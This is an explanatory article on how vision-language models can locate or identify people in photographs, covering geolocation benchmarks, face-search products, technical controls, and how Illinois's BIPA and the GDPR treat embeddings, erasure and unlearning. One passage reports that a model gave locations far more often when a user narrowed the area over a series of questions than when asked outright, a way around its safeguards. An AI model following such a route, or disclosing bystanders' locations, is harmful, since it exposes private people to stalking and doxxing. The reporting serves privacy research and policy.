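### Working out where a photograph was taken

A model can sometimes infer a location from buildings, plants or road markings, even when the picture contains no readable sign. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, a February 2026 report from a project funded by the UK AI Security Institute, lists identification, stalking-related harms such as doxxing, and covert surveillance among the risks. It also notes that deleting a photograph's GPS data doesn't prevent a model from inferring the location.

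The report overstates what tests have found when it describes VLMs as able to locate any given photograph with striking accuracy. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, asked models where 1,200 real photographs were taken, and GPT-5 placed 28.7% of them within a kilometre. By coincidence, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Mission*, reported the same figure for a method they designed to locate photographs.

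Yang and colleagues mainly studied whether a model should answer. Human annotators decided whether the right response to each picture was an exact location, only a city or country, or no location. They considered whether the photographer seemed to want to share the place, who was visible, and whether the picture showed something sensitive, such as a protest or a child. About 61% of the photographs showed either bystanders in the background or people who were in the foreground only incidentally, two categories that matter for private individuals.

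The table shows the results for a simple question about where the picture was taken, in percent.

| Model | Gave a location when it should have declined | More precise than appropriate | Less precise than appropriate | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.5 | 47.6 | 7.1 | 28.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 45.6 | 6.9 | 23.9 |
| o3 | 72.0 | 38.9 | 11.4 | 25.0 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 67.5 | 34.0 | 22.8 | 9.8 |
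| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.4 | 11.5 | 39.2 | 10.1 |

The first column covers only the photographs for which the annotators wanted no location given. It counts wrong locations as well as right ones, so GPT-5's 83.5% doesn't mean it exposed that many people. The last column treats refusals as errors, so Claude Sonnet 4's score may understate how well it can locate photographs.

A visible face made the models only slightly more cautious. In a closer analysis of five OpenAI models, when a face was visible, all five declined less often than the annotators thought appropriate.

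Knowing a location to within a kilometre rarely identifies anyone, because thousands of people may live or work in that area. It becomes much more useful when combined with a first name or a face to compare. But if a picture was taken in the bookkeeper's front garden, its exact location would be her home address, even if the user never learned her name.

### Products that start with a face match

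Some systems combine a face search engine with a language model. In 2024, two Harvard students demonstrated one called I-XRAY, which connected camera glasses to a face search engine and then used a language model to extract a name and other personal details from the results. The students didn't release the software. Their video showed the system working on strangers in public, but a demonstration of successes can't show how often it failed or named the wrong person.

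The language model in such a system only reads web pages that another program has already selected by face, so making it unlearn the bookkeeper's face would not affect this step. The model could stop this step by refusing, but it would have to detect that a request to summarise text was part of an attempt to identify a stranger.

Clearview AI, a company that has faced legal action over its face database, is testing a more elaborate tool for investigators called InquiryIQ. *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (Lacsina, September 2026), citing the magazine WIRED, reports that the prototype starts from a possible face match and searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates. Clearview says it has not released the tool to police and that a human would have to verify the results. It also argues that automation could leave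 a clearer record of how an investigator found each piece of information.

Human checking matters because errors accumulate. If the face match and four later links are each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole profile is right only about 77% of the time. A mistake in the face match is the worst, because everything found afterward may be accurate information about the wrong person.

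Smart glasses could bring face matching to ordinary users. In June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that Meta had put inactive face recognition code in the phone app for its glasses. The feature, called NameTag internally, was built to identify people in the camera's view and alert the wearer. More than 50 million phones had the app. WIRED analysed the version Meta released a day later and found that the code was gone. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had not decided whether to launch the feature.

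In *VICTORY*, a statement from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credited public pressure for Meta's removal of the code. The removal does not commit Meta to leaving the code out, and Meta could add it again in a later update.

Smart glasses without face recognition can also help identify people from context. A wearer could ask an ordinary VLM to read the badge on the bookkeeper's apron. *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera* (Kimery, 2026) reports that Meta's AI can analyse the surroundings without turning on the recording light, so she might not know that the camera was on. By October, regulators in several countries were moving from warnings to restrictions on such glasses, according to *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* (Kimery, 2026).

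### Do limits on VLMs matter while face search engines exist?

A developer might argue that restricting VLMs achieves little, because anyone who wants to identify a stranger can get better results from a face search engine such as PimEyes than from a chatbot. The restriction would then mainly inconvenience people with good reasons for asking, such as blind users.

This argument is fairly strong for the bookkeeper. If a face search engine has indexed her captioned staff portrait, someone with a clear picture from the fair could find her without a VLM. The argument is weaker for a person with no photographs online, because a face search can't find them, but a VLM might identify them from a badge and a list of helpers.

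The usual reply is that restrictions still affect how much it costs to identify someone, how much skill it takes, and the scale at which it can be done. Many people who would ask an assistant "Who is this?" don't know that face search engines exist, or wouldn't pay for one. Users of these engines also have to open the results, decide which ones show the right person, and look elsewhere for more details. An assistant that does all this makes the search easy for people who lack the patience or experience to do it themselves.

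Scale may matter more. If an investigator needs half an hour to research each person in a photograph of a demonstration, researching 200 people would take 100 hours, so the investigator has good reason to research only a few. An automated tool could research all of them. The privacy experts in Lacsina's report worry that people will lose the protection this effort provides.

A refusal by one company's assistant doesn't make identification harder for everyone. Qwen3-VL linked evidence about as well as any model in MultiPriv and almost never refused. An organisation with a programmer could connect a similar open model to a search engine, and students evidently built I-XRAY without a large organisation. Like unlearning, restrictions on commercial VLMs therefore mainly deter casual users.

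The existence of face search engines is a reason to regulate them as well as a reason to leave VLMs alone. If a regulator restricted face search while assistants could still combine clues to identify people, some users would switch to assistants.

### Controls on tools and purpose

Developers can limit how precisely a model gives any location, for instance by allowing it to name only the country. Yang and colleagues object that such a rule sets the same limit whatever the picture shows. Naming only the country is useless to a tourist asking about a famous landmark, while even naming the city may reveal too much about a photograph of a protest. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed the least in their test of simple questions, but its answers were less precise than appropriate for 39% of the photographs.

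Models seem to be better at judging how much detail is appropriate than at limiting their answers to it. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 written guidelines and three levels of detail to choose from, it agreed with the annotators 64.7% of the time. In its ordinary answers, it gave the right level of detail only 45.3% of the time. Adding three examples of similar photographs with suitable responses reduced its rate of over-disclosure by 24.9%. The researchers had chosen examples to match each picture, which a commercial product would need to do automatically.

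Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, found that a model's internal states before it answers indicate the appropriate level of detail, even when the answer gives too much. Their method reads the level from those states and steers the model towards that level as it writes. This improved the responses of four VLMs with only modest changes in their general abilities. As with CLRP, someone who downloads the weights could leave this step out.

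Both methods deal with places. To stop a model from finding names, a developer would also have to control its search tool. A filter could check each search before it runs and block any that combine clues from a picture to identify someone. The filter would have to cover tattoos, clothing, signs and companions as well as faces, since any of them can lead to the person's name.

The person who tested Claude suggested allowing such searches only when the picture appears to show a public event or comes from public media. The model can then judge the setting, which partly avoids the circular problem of having to recognise someone to know whether they are a public figure. A speaker on a conference stage would qualify. The school fair is a harder case because it is open to the public and has a banner, but helping at a stall does not make someone a public figure.

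A developer could instead ask why the user wants the name. But a user who has found a lost camera and one who wants to harass the bookkeeper may ask the same question, and either can claim to be organising a reunion. In the Claude test, the only person named in an answer was the one the user said had experienced security problems at a conference. This may be a coincidence, but a protective-sounding reason might make a model more likely to search.

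Suspicious wording is also a poor guide to a user's purpose. Yang and colleagues tested o3 on photographs it should have declined to locate. It gave a location for 19% of them when the request was an obvious attempt to get around its rules, 72% when the question was simple, and 99% when the user asked a series of questions that gradually narrowed the area. A control that examines each message separately would miss this gradual narrowing, so the developer would have to consider the whole conversation.

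Without having to guess a user's motives, a company could limit how many different strangers one account can research. It could also keep records of unusual activity. These measures would make it harder to identify everyone at a demonstration, but they wouldn't protect the bookkeeper if her former partner searched only for her.

Even if the model's search tool is well controlled, the user can have the model read a badge and a banner in the image, then type the text into a search engine. To prevent this, a developer would have to stop the model from reading any text near a person, and a blind visitor could no longer ask it which stall sells seedlings.

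## What do the Illinois biometric law and the GDPR require?

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both limit what a company may do with a picture of a person. BIPA prohibits companies from collecting any of a short list of bodily measurements without permission. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including an ordinary photograph, and often gives that person a right to have it erased. Reading a name badge in a photo would therefore fall outside BIPA, but the name can be personal data under the GDPR.

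### What BIPA covers

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) lists retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and any "scan of hand or face geometry" as biometric identifiers. It excludes photographs, demographic data and physical descriptions such as hair colour. It also protects "biometric information", which is any information based on a biometric identifier and used to identify someone.

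BIPA's exclusion of photographs does not extend to face geometry scanned from them. The photo company Shutterfly argued that the law applied only to scans made in person. According to Fortune (2017), a judge rejected this because the law protects face geometry, which software can also take from a picture. A developer can therefore store the bookkeeper's staff portrait without breaching BIPA, but needs her consent to scan her face geometry from it.

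Before collecting a biometric identifier, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. It must also get a written release, which since 2024 can be signed electronically. A company that holds such data must publish a retention policy and destroy the data once the original purpose has been satisfied or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. The bookkeeper has never interacted with the developer, so it is unclear when her three years would start.

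BIPA lets people sue without waiting for a regulator, which is its main strength. The Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2019 that they don't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. A court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual damages if these are higher. It can also award legal fees and order a company to change its practices.

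Until 2024, each scan could count as a separate violation. If a developer had scanned the bookkeeper's face in ten passes through its training data, she could have claimed damages for ten violations. Under the amended law, repeated collection of the same identifier from the same person by the same method counts as one violation. A federal appeals court held in April 2026 that this limit also applies to cases that were pending when the law changed, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). However, the Illinois Supreme Court has final authority on questions of Illinois law.

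Damages can still reach billions of dollars. Techlicious estimated that Apple could owe $32.5 billion in a case about its Photos app, or $5,000 for each of about 6.5 million people. At the $1,000 rate for negligent violations, the total would be $6.5 billion.

### Data that cannot identify and data that does not

The Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024) is the leading appeals court ruling on whether face data must be able to identify someone for the Illinois law to cover it. The plaintiff had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's software found each face, cropped and straightened it, and converted it into a string of numbers called a face signature. The software compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had enabled face recognition, then immediately deleted the signature.

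A lower court had thought it unreasonable to expect Facebook to get consent from strangers. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because BIPA protects everyone's data, not just customers'. The same reading would protect the bookkeeper when someone else uploads her photo to a VLM.

The plaintiff still lost. The court held that a scan of face geometry is a biometric identifier only if it can identify someone, and he had no evidence that his face signature could. It could predict his age and gender, but too many people share those for them to identify him. The system had once wrongly matched him to a woman.

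The court distinguished an earlier lawsuit in which Apple had argued that it did not use its face scans to identify anyone. Meta instead argued, successfully, that it could not identify non-users from their face scans. The developer of a VLM that can identify people but refuses to is in Apple's position.

One weakness of the ruling is that the plaintiff was unidentifiable partly because Facebook had no template of him to compare with his face signature. Facebook used the same kind of signature to recognise its users. Meta's evidence that nobody could reverse the signature doesn't prove that it can't be used to identify someone, because a system can match two signatures without reversing either. With a VLM, the user can provide the image to compare against by uploading the bookkeeper's staff portrait.

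Later rulings have continued to focus on what a company could do. In *Delgado v. Meta*, a case about voice recordings, a federal judge in California refused to end the lawsuit before trial. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains that the plaintiff had evidence that Meta could link recordings to identities, and that it didn't matter whether Meta had done so. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) dates the decision to May 2026.

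Judges also disagree about who must be able to identify the person. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) describes several cases in which the court required that the company itself could identify the person, for instance because it also had their name or email address. Ferrero argues that it should be enough if anyone could identify them. Otherwise, a company could collect the faces of millions of non-users and pass them to someone able to name them. Some judges don't think BIPA requires the data to identify anyone.

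The narrower reading would help a developer that knows only the bookkeeper's face, but it would help less if the developer's VLM had a search tool that could find her captioned portrait.

### Is an image embedding a scan of face geometry?

None of these rulings concerned a VLM's image embedding, so whether BIPA covers one is open to argument. A developer would point out that CLIP's embedding represents the whole picture, including the seedlings and the banner, and that nobody programmed CLIP to measure faces. Ferrero describes a similar case, *Martell v. X*, which concerned a digital fingerprint that the social network X used to find copies of the same image. The judge dismissed the claim because comparing whole images doesn't imply that anyone has scanned a face, but he added that BIPA could cover a fingerprint that did store face geometry.

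The bookkeeper's lawyer would reply that CLIP's embeddings can match faces in practice, and that George and colleagues found the directions in those embeddings along which people differ. This is evidence that an embedding can help identify someone, but a court could still decide that the embedding isn't a scan of face geometry.

A case about Apple's voice assistant, Siri, is a useful comparison. Siri converts speech into lists of numbers to work out what a user is saying, not who is speaking. According to Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026), an Illinois court still let users sue as a group and found it plausible that those numbers could identify speakers. The court did not decide whether Apple had broken the law.

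The Photos case is closer still because it concerns faces. Apple's software reduces each face to a "faceprint" of 128 numbers and uses it to group pictures of the same person. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 a federal judge refused to decide without a trial whether these numbers are scans of face geometry or whether they can identify anyone. The judge ruled out claims based only on cropped pictures of faces.

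If it takes a trial to settle the legal status of a faceprint made for recognising people, the status of a general image embedding is at least as uncertain. A legal claim against a VLM's developer seems weakest when the model describes a crowded fair and strongest when it compares two portraits at a user's request. A developer that advertises how well its model matches faces would also give plaintiffs evidence to use against it.

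Judges have ruled for both sides in lawsuits over event photographs. In February 2026, a judge let graduates sue as a group over a photographer's use of facial recognition to find and sell their pictures, according to *Illinois Graduate Class Certified In BIPA Case Against Ceremony Photographer* (Mealey's, 2026). In April, another judge dismissed a claim about a photo-sharing service at university events because the plaintiff hadn't adequately alleged that the service collected biometric data, according to *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

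Lawsuits now also involve AI models. Cities 92.9, an Illinois news outlet, describes a complaint that Google's Gemini scanned a man's face when he asked it to edit his photograph. *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*, published by Biometric Update, reports that journalists and audiobook narrators accuse several companies of extracting their voiceprints to train foundation models. These are allegations, but a ruling on the voice cases could show how BIPA applies to training.

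### Who controls the data

A developer can be responsible only for data it controls. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, the plaintiffs complained that Samsung's Gallery app made templates of the faces in their photographs. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, dismissed the case in August 2026 because the plaintiffs hadn't plausibly alleged that the templates ever left their phones or that Samsung could use them. The court compared Samsung to a company that sells a drawing aid and never sees the portraits its customers make.

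The court assumed, without deciding, that BIPA covers face templates. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data* (2026) notes that a company would need a different defence if it kept access to the data or received it on its servers. In the Apple case, the judge held that encryption doesn't stop Apple from controlling faceprints that it synchronises through its servers. Whether Apple controls faceprints that stay on users' devices is a question for trial.

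A company that releases an open VLM therefore has a good defence when somebody runs the model on a laptop to compare pictures of the bookkeeper. That defence doesn't cover embeddings the company computes on its own machines, whether during training or when running a hosted chatbot. Deleting the chatbot's embeddings within seconds may not help, because the Ninth Circuit left open whether creating and quickly deleting a face signature counts as collecting it.

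The person with the laptop isn't obviously exempt from BIPA, which applies to private entities, a term that includes any individual. The law excludes state and local government agencies, so it would not apply to an Illinois police department that used the same model.

### When a photograph becomes biometric data under the GDPR

Under Article 4(14) of the GDPR, biometric data are personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. The article gives facial images as an example, but under Recital 51, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, photographs are biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication.

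Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Another exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves. That exception would be hard to apply to the bookkeeper, because her employer and running club published her pictures.

Article 9 differs from BIPA because it refers to purpose. Under BIPA, it may be enough that a company could identify someone. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in its guidelines on video devices that a shop that estimates customers' age and gender to choose advertisements falls outside Article 9 if its system doesn't create templates that uniquely identify them.

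By the same reasoning, a VLM that computes image features to describe a green apron probably falls outside Article 9. If a user asks whether the woman in the apron is the same woman as in a staff portrait, the purpose becomes identification. A developer that trains its model to refuse such questions can cite the refusals as evidence that it doesn't process faces to identify people. Refusals may therefore help a developer more under Article 9 than under BIPA.

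The rest of the GDPR still applies. A recognisable photograph of the bookkeeper is personal data whether or not anyone measures her face, so the developer needs a legal basis to train on it. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so it may not apply to a user who asks about her out of curiosity. This exemption doesn't cover the company that runs the chatbot.

### What erasure covers

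Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their data erased on certain grounds, including unlawful processing, withdrawn consent, and the company no longer needing the data. If a developer relies on its "legitimate interests" to train a model, a person whose data it used can object, and the developer must then erase the data unless it has overriding grounds to keep it. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims.

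Erasure covers photographs, captions, stored embeddings and any logs that relate to her. If the developer passed her data to other companies, Article 19 requires it to tell them about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the developer made the data public, Article 17 requires it to take reasonable steps, given the cost and available technology, to tell others processing the data that she has requested erasure. The allowance for cost does not apply to erasing the developer's own copies.

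The GDPR doesn't define erasure. In 2018, the Austrian regulator accepted that a company could erase data by anonymising them, provided that nobody could restore the link to the person without disproportionate effort. It didn't require that recovery be impossible for ever. The decision is a helpful precedent for unlearning, although it concerned customer records and other regulators don't have to follow it.

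### Does a model contain personal data?

If a model's parameters contain the bookkeeper's data, Article 17 may require the developer to change the model. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models don't store personal data. The models break text into small pieces and learn numerical relations between them, and the authority considered those numbers too abstract to relate to a particular person. A model may sometimes output personal data, but the authority argued that this doesn't show the model stores them.

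On this view, people can't demand the erasure of anything in the model itself, but they can still make demands about what users enter and what the system outputs. Hamburg also concluded that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, this doesn't by itself make it unlawful for another company to use it.

The EDPB took a different position in Opinion 28/2024, published that December. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for everyone in the training data, that someone could extract their personal data from the model or that ordinary queries would reveal it. A regulator must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. It should also consider who has access to the model, which makes the test harder to pass for a model anyone can download.

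Hamburg and the EDPB disagree partly about what it means for a model to contain personal data. Hamburg asks whether the parameters hold information about a person in a form the law would recognise as data, while the EDPB asks whether someone could realistically extract that information. The evidence on VLMs fits the EDPB's approach better. Webster and Furon extracted many people's names from CLIP models, and it would be odd if those names counted as personal data only after someone had extracted them.

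Those people were celebrities, however. A model may fail the EDPB's anonymity test because it can name an actor, yet contain nothing about the bookkeeper. The GDPR would then apply to the model, but her right to erasure covers only data about her. She and others in the training data may have nothing in the parameters to erase.

Court rulings since then haven't settled the dispute. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes aren't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't reverse the codes. The case wasn't about AI, but the ruling helps a developer that can't identify anyone from its model's parameters. In May 2025, a higher regional court in Cologne refused an urgent request to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, provisionally accepting that Meta could rely on legitimate interests.

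Copyright courts have dealt more directly with what a model contains. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because the models could reproduce them from simple prompts. A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of the pictures it was trained on, because it didn't store them. Neither ruling interprets the GDPR, but the bookkeeper's lawyer would cite the Munich ruling against the developer, whose lawyer would respond with the London one.

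The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. Information would not be personal data for a company that has no realistic means of identifying the person. A new exception to Article 9 would cover sensitive data that remain in an AI system or its training data despite efforts to keep them out. A developer that found such data would have to remove them or, if removal took disproportionate effort, stop them from appearing in outputs or reaching others.

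The proposal would give output filters, and perhaps refusals, a legal role they don't have now. It has no legal effect until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree to it, so developers can't yet rely on it as a defence.

### The Clearview cases

Both laws apply to Clearview AI, a company that clearly identifies people. It built its face search engine by collecting billions of photographs from the web and computing an embedding of each face.

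The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under BIPA in 2020. Clearview argued that the First Amendment's free speech protections covered its business, but an Illinois court rejected this and let the case continue, according to the ACLU of Illinois. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies and individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States. It also agreed not to serve Illinois state and local agencies, including the police, for five years.

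Under the settlement, Illinois residents can ask Clearview to keep them out of its search results, but they must submit a photograph, which Clearview uses to recognise and block their faces. The remedy therefore resembles refusal more than deletion, and it works only if Clearview continues to recognise the people who have opted out.

Other people sued Clearview in federal court, and Inside Class Actions' *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview* (2022) reports that the court refused to dismiss their BIPA claims. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so the settlement a judge approved in March 2025 gave the people whose faces it had collected a 23% stake in the company. That stake was then worth about $52 million, and they will receive more if Clearview's business does well.

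European regulators have imposed larger penalties, but these have had less effect. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The regulators also ordered Clearview to delete data about people in their countries. France fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 because it hadn't shown that it was complying with the order.

Clearview maintains that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. Because it has no office in the EU, regulators there have few assets to seize and nobody local to compel. The Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In Britain, Clearview persuaded a tribunal in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction over it, but a higher tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025.

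In the case most relevant to deletion, Hamburg's data protection authority ordered Clearview in 2021 to delete the numerical profile it had computed from one man's face. The order didn't cover his photographs or anybody else's profile. The privacy group noyb, which supported the complaint, criticised the order as too narrow because Clearview could find his face online again and compute a new profile.

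This is consistent with Hamburg's later paper on language models, because Clearview stored a separate profile for each face and used it to find people, whereas a VLM's parameters are shared among everyone in the training data. A VLM developer would be closer to Clearview if it stored an embedding of every picture in a searchable index. It is also easier to enforce the GDPR against large developers than against Clearview, because the developers have offices and paying customers in Europe.

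The EU's AI Act prohibits some of what Clearview did. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban probably doesn't cover ordinary VLM training. Under the Commission's guidelines, it doesn't apply to collecting faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people, because such a system doesn't recognise anyone. A VLM that can name people from memory is harder to classify, but its parameters are not a database in the usual sense.

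### One request under both laws

Suppose the bookkeeper writes to a company that runs a chatbot and has also released an open version of its VLM. She attaches her staff portrait. She asks the company to delete her pictures and make sure the model can't connect her face with her name or address.

If Elmsworth is in Illinois, BIPA doesn't require the company to delete anything at her request. She can check whether it has published a retention policy, and she can sue if she believes it scanned her face without her written release. She would need evidence that her portrait was in the training data, that the embedding counts as a biometric identifier, and that enough of the events took place in Illinois. She generally has five years to sue, so a claim about an old model may be too late. If she won, the court could order the company to destroy any face data it held about her.

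If Elmsworth is in Ireland, the company normally has one month to respond to her request, or up to three if it is complex. The company may ask for more information to confirm who she is. Under Article 11, it doesn't have to comply if it can show that it can't tell which data are hers, unless she supplies the information it needs to find them.

Searching the training set for her face creates a problem under both laws, because the search would also process the faces of millions of people who haven't consented. In Europe, the company would be processing biometric data to identify someone, which Article 9 of the GDPR forbids unless an exception applies. In Illinois, it might be collecting face geometry from everyone in the dataset.

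A safer approach is to ask her for the addresses of the web pages and search the dataset for those addresses and her name. This could miss copies on other sites, but it doesn't require scanning anybody's face. If the company finds both of her captioned pictures and her objection succeeds, then under the GDPR it should delete them and must not add them again the next time it collects data from the web.

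The company then has to check what the model outputs about her. It could show the model her portrait and other pictures she supplies, ask in several ways who she is, and record the answers. If the model gives her correct address, she has a claim even on Hamburg's view, because the output is personal data. A wrong address can also be personal data if the model presents it as hers, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.

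The model will most likely fail to identify her. The company could then argue that the parameters contain nothing about her to erase. To satisfy the EDPB, it would need more evidence than a few questions the model failed to answer, especially for the open version, which other people can examine and retrain.

### Refusal, unlearning and retraining

The table separates what the legal texts and rulings settle from what is still debatable. It applies if the company does not have the bookkeeper's consent.

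| Measure | Law | Settled | Open to argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | BIPA | Consent must come before collection, so a later refusal can't replace it | Whether computing an embedding is collection at all |
| Refusal | GDPR | It doesn't erase her pictures from the training data | Whether it is enough for the model, as Hamburg's view suggests |
| Approximate unlearning | BIPA | It doesn't undo an earlier violation | Whether it makes the model's embeddings unable to identify her |
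| Approximate unlearning | GDPR | It doesn't replace deleting the pictures | How much must be gone, and who has to prove it |
| Retraining without her data | BIPA | It doesn't undo an earlier violation | Whether a court would order it |
| Retraining without her data | GDPR | It removes her from the new model's training data | Whether a regulator could demand it for one person |

A chatbot computes an embedding of a picture before it refuses to identify the person in it. If that embedding is a biometric identifier under BIPA, the company has already collected it by the time the chatbot refuses. Blurring the face before the picture reaches the encoder is a better legal defence, if the blur is strong enough, because the company can argue that it never measured the face.

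Under the GDPR, a developer that trained a model on a person's portrait is responsible for its own copy of the portrait and for whatever the model learned from it. The case for having the model refuse to identify that person assumes that the model processes their data only in its output. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to search engines in its 2014 *Google Spain* ruling, which required Google to remove certain links from the results for a person's name, although the original pages could stay online. But Google, unlike the developer, was only linking to pages that others had published.

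In April 2023, Italy's data protection regulator required OpenAI to let people, including those who didn't use ChatGPT, have false information about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. This shows that technical difficulty doesn't end a developer's duties, but it doesn't settle whether blocking an answer counts as erasing the information.

Approximate unlearning fits best with the EDPB's opinion, which suggests letting people report personal data that a model has memorised so that the developer can consider unlearning it. It is hard to prove that unlearning worked. If a model no longer gives a person's address but still names their friends, the training has probably not erased everything. If rounding the weights to four bits brings an answer back, a regulator could reasonably say that recovery takes little effort. A hosted chatbot would meet the Austrian standard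 more easily because its users can't round or retrain the weights.

BIPA has no comparable test for a model's parameters. Unlearning would help under BIPA mainly if it stopped the image encoder from producing embeddings that can be matched to her. Most of the methods leave the encoder unchanged, so it might still be possible to match her face, which BIPA might cover. These methods might remove her address, but BIPA doesn't protect addresses.

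Retraining without her pictures is the strongest answer to an erasure request, because the new model never learns from them. According to the EDPB's opinion, regulators can order a company to erase a dataset or even a whole model that it developed unlawfully, if this is proportionate. A regulator is more likely to consider this where the training was unlawful for millions of people than where one person has objected. For a single request, the regulator might let the company delete the pictures now, filter the outputs, and leave her out of the next model it already plans to train. No provision of the GDPR expressly allows this compromise, which would leave her data in the current model for months.

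A retrained model can still compare a visitor's new photograph of the bookkeeper with her staff portrait. That comparison is a new act under both laws. The company needs a lawful basis for it in Europe and, if the features count as face geometry, the bookkeeper's written release in Illinois.
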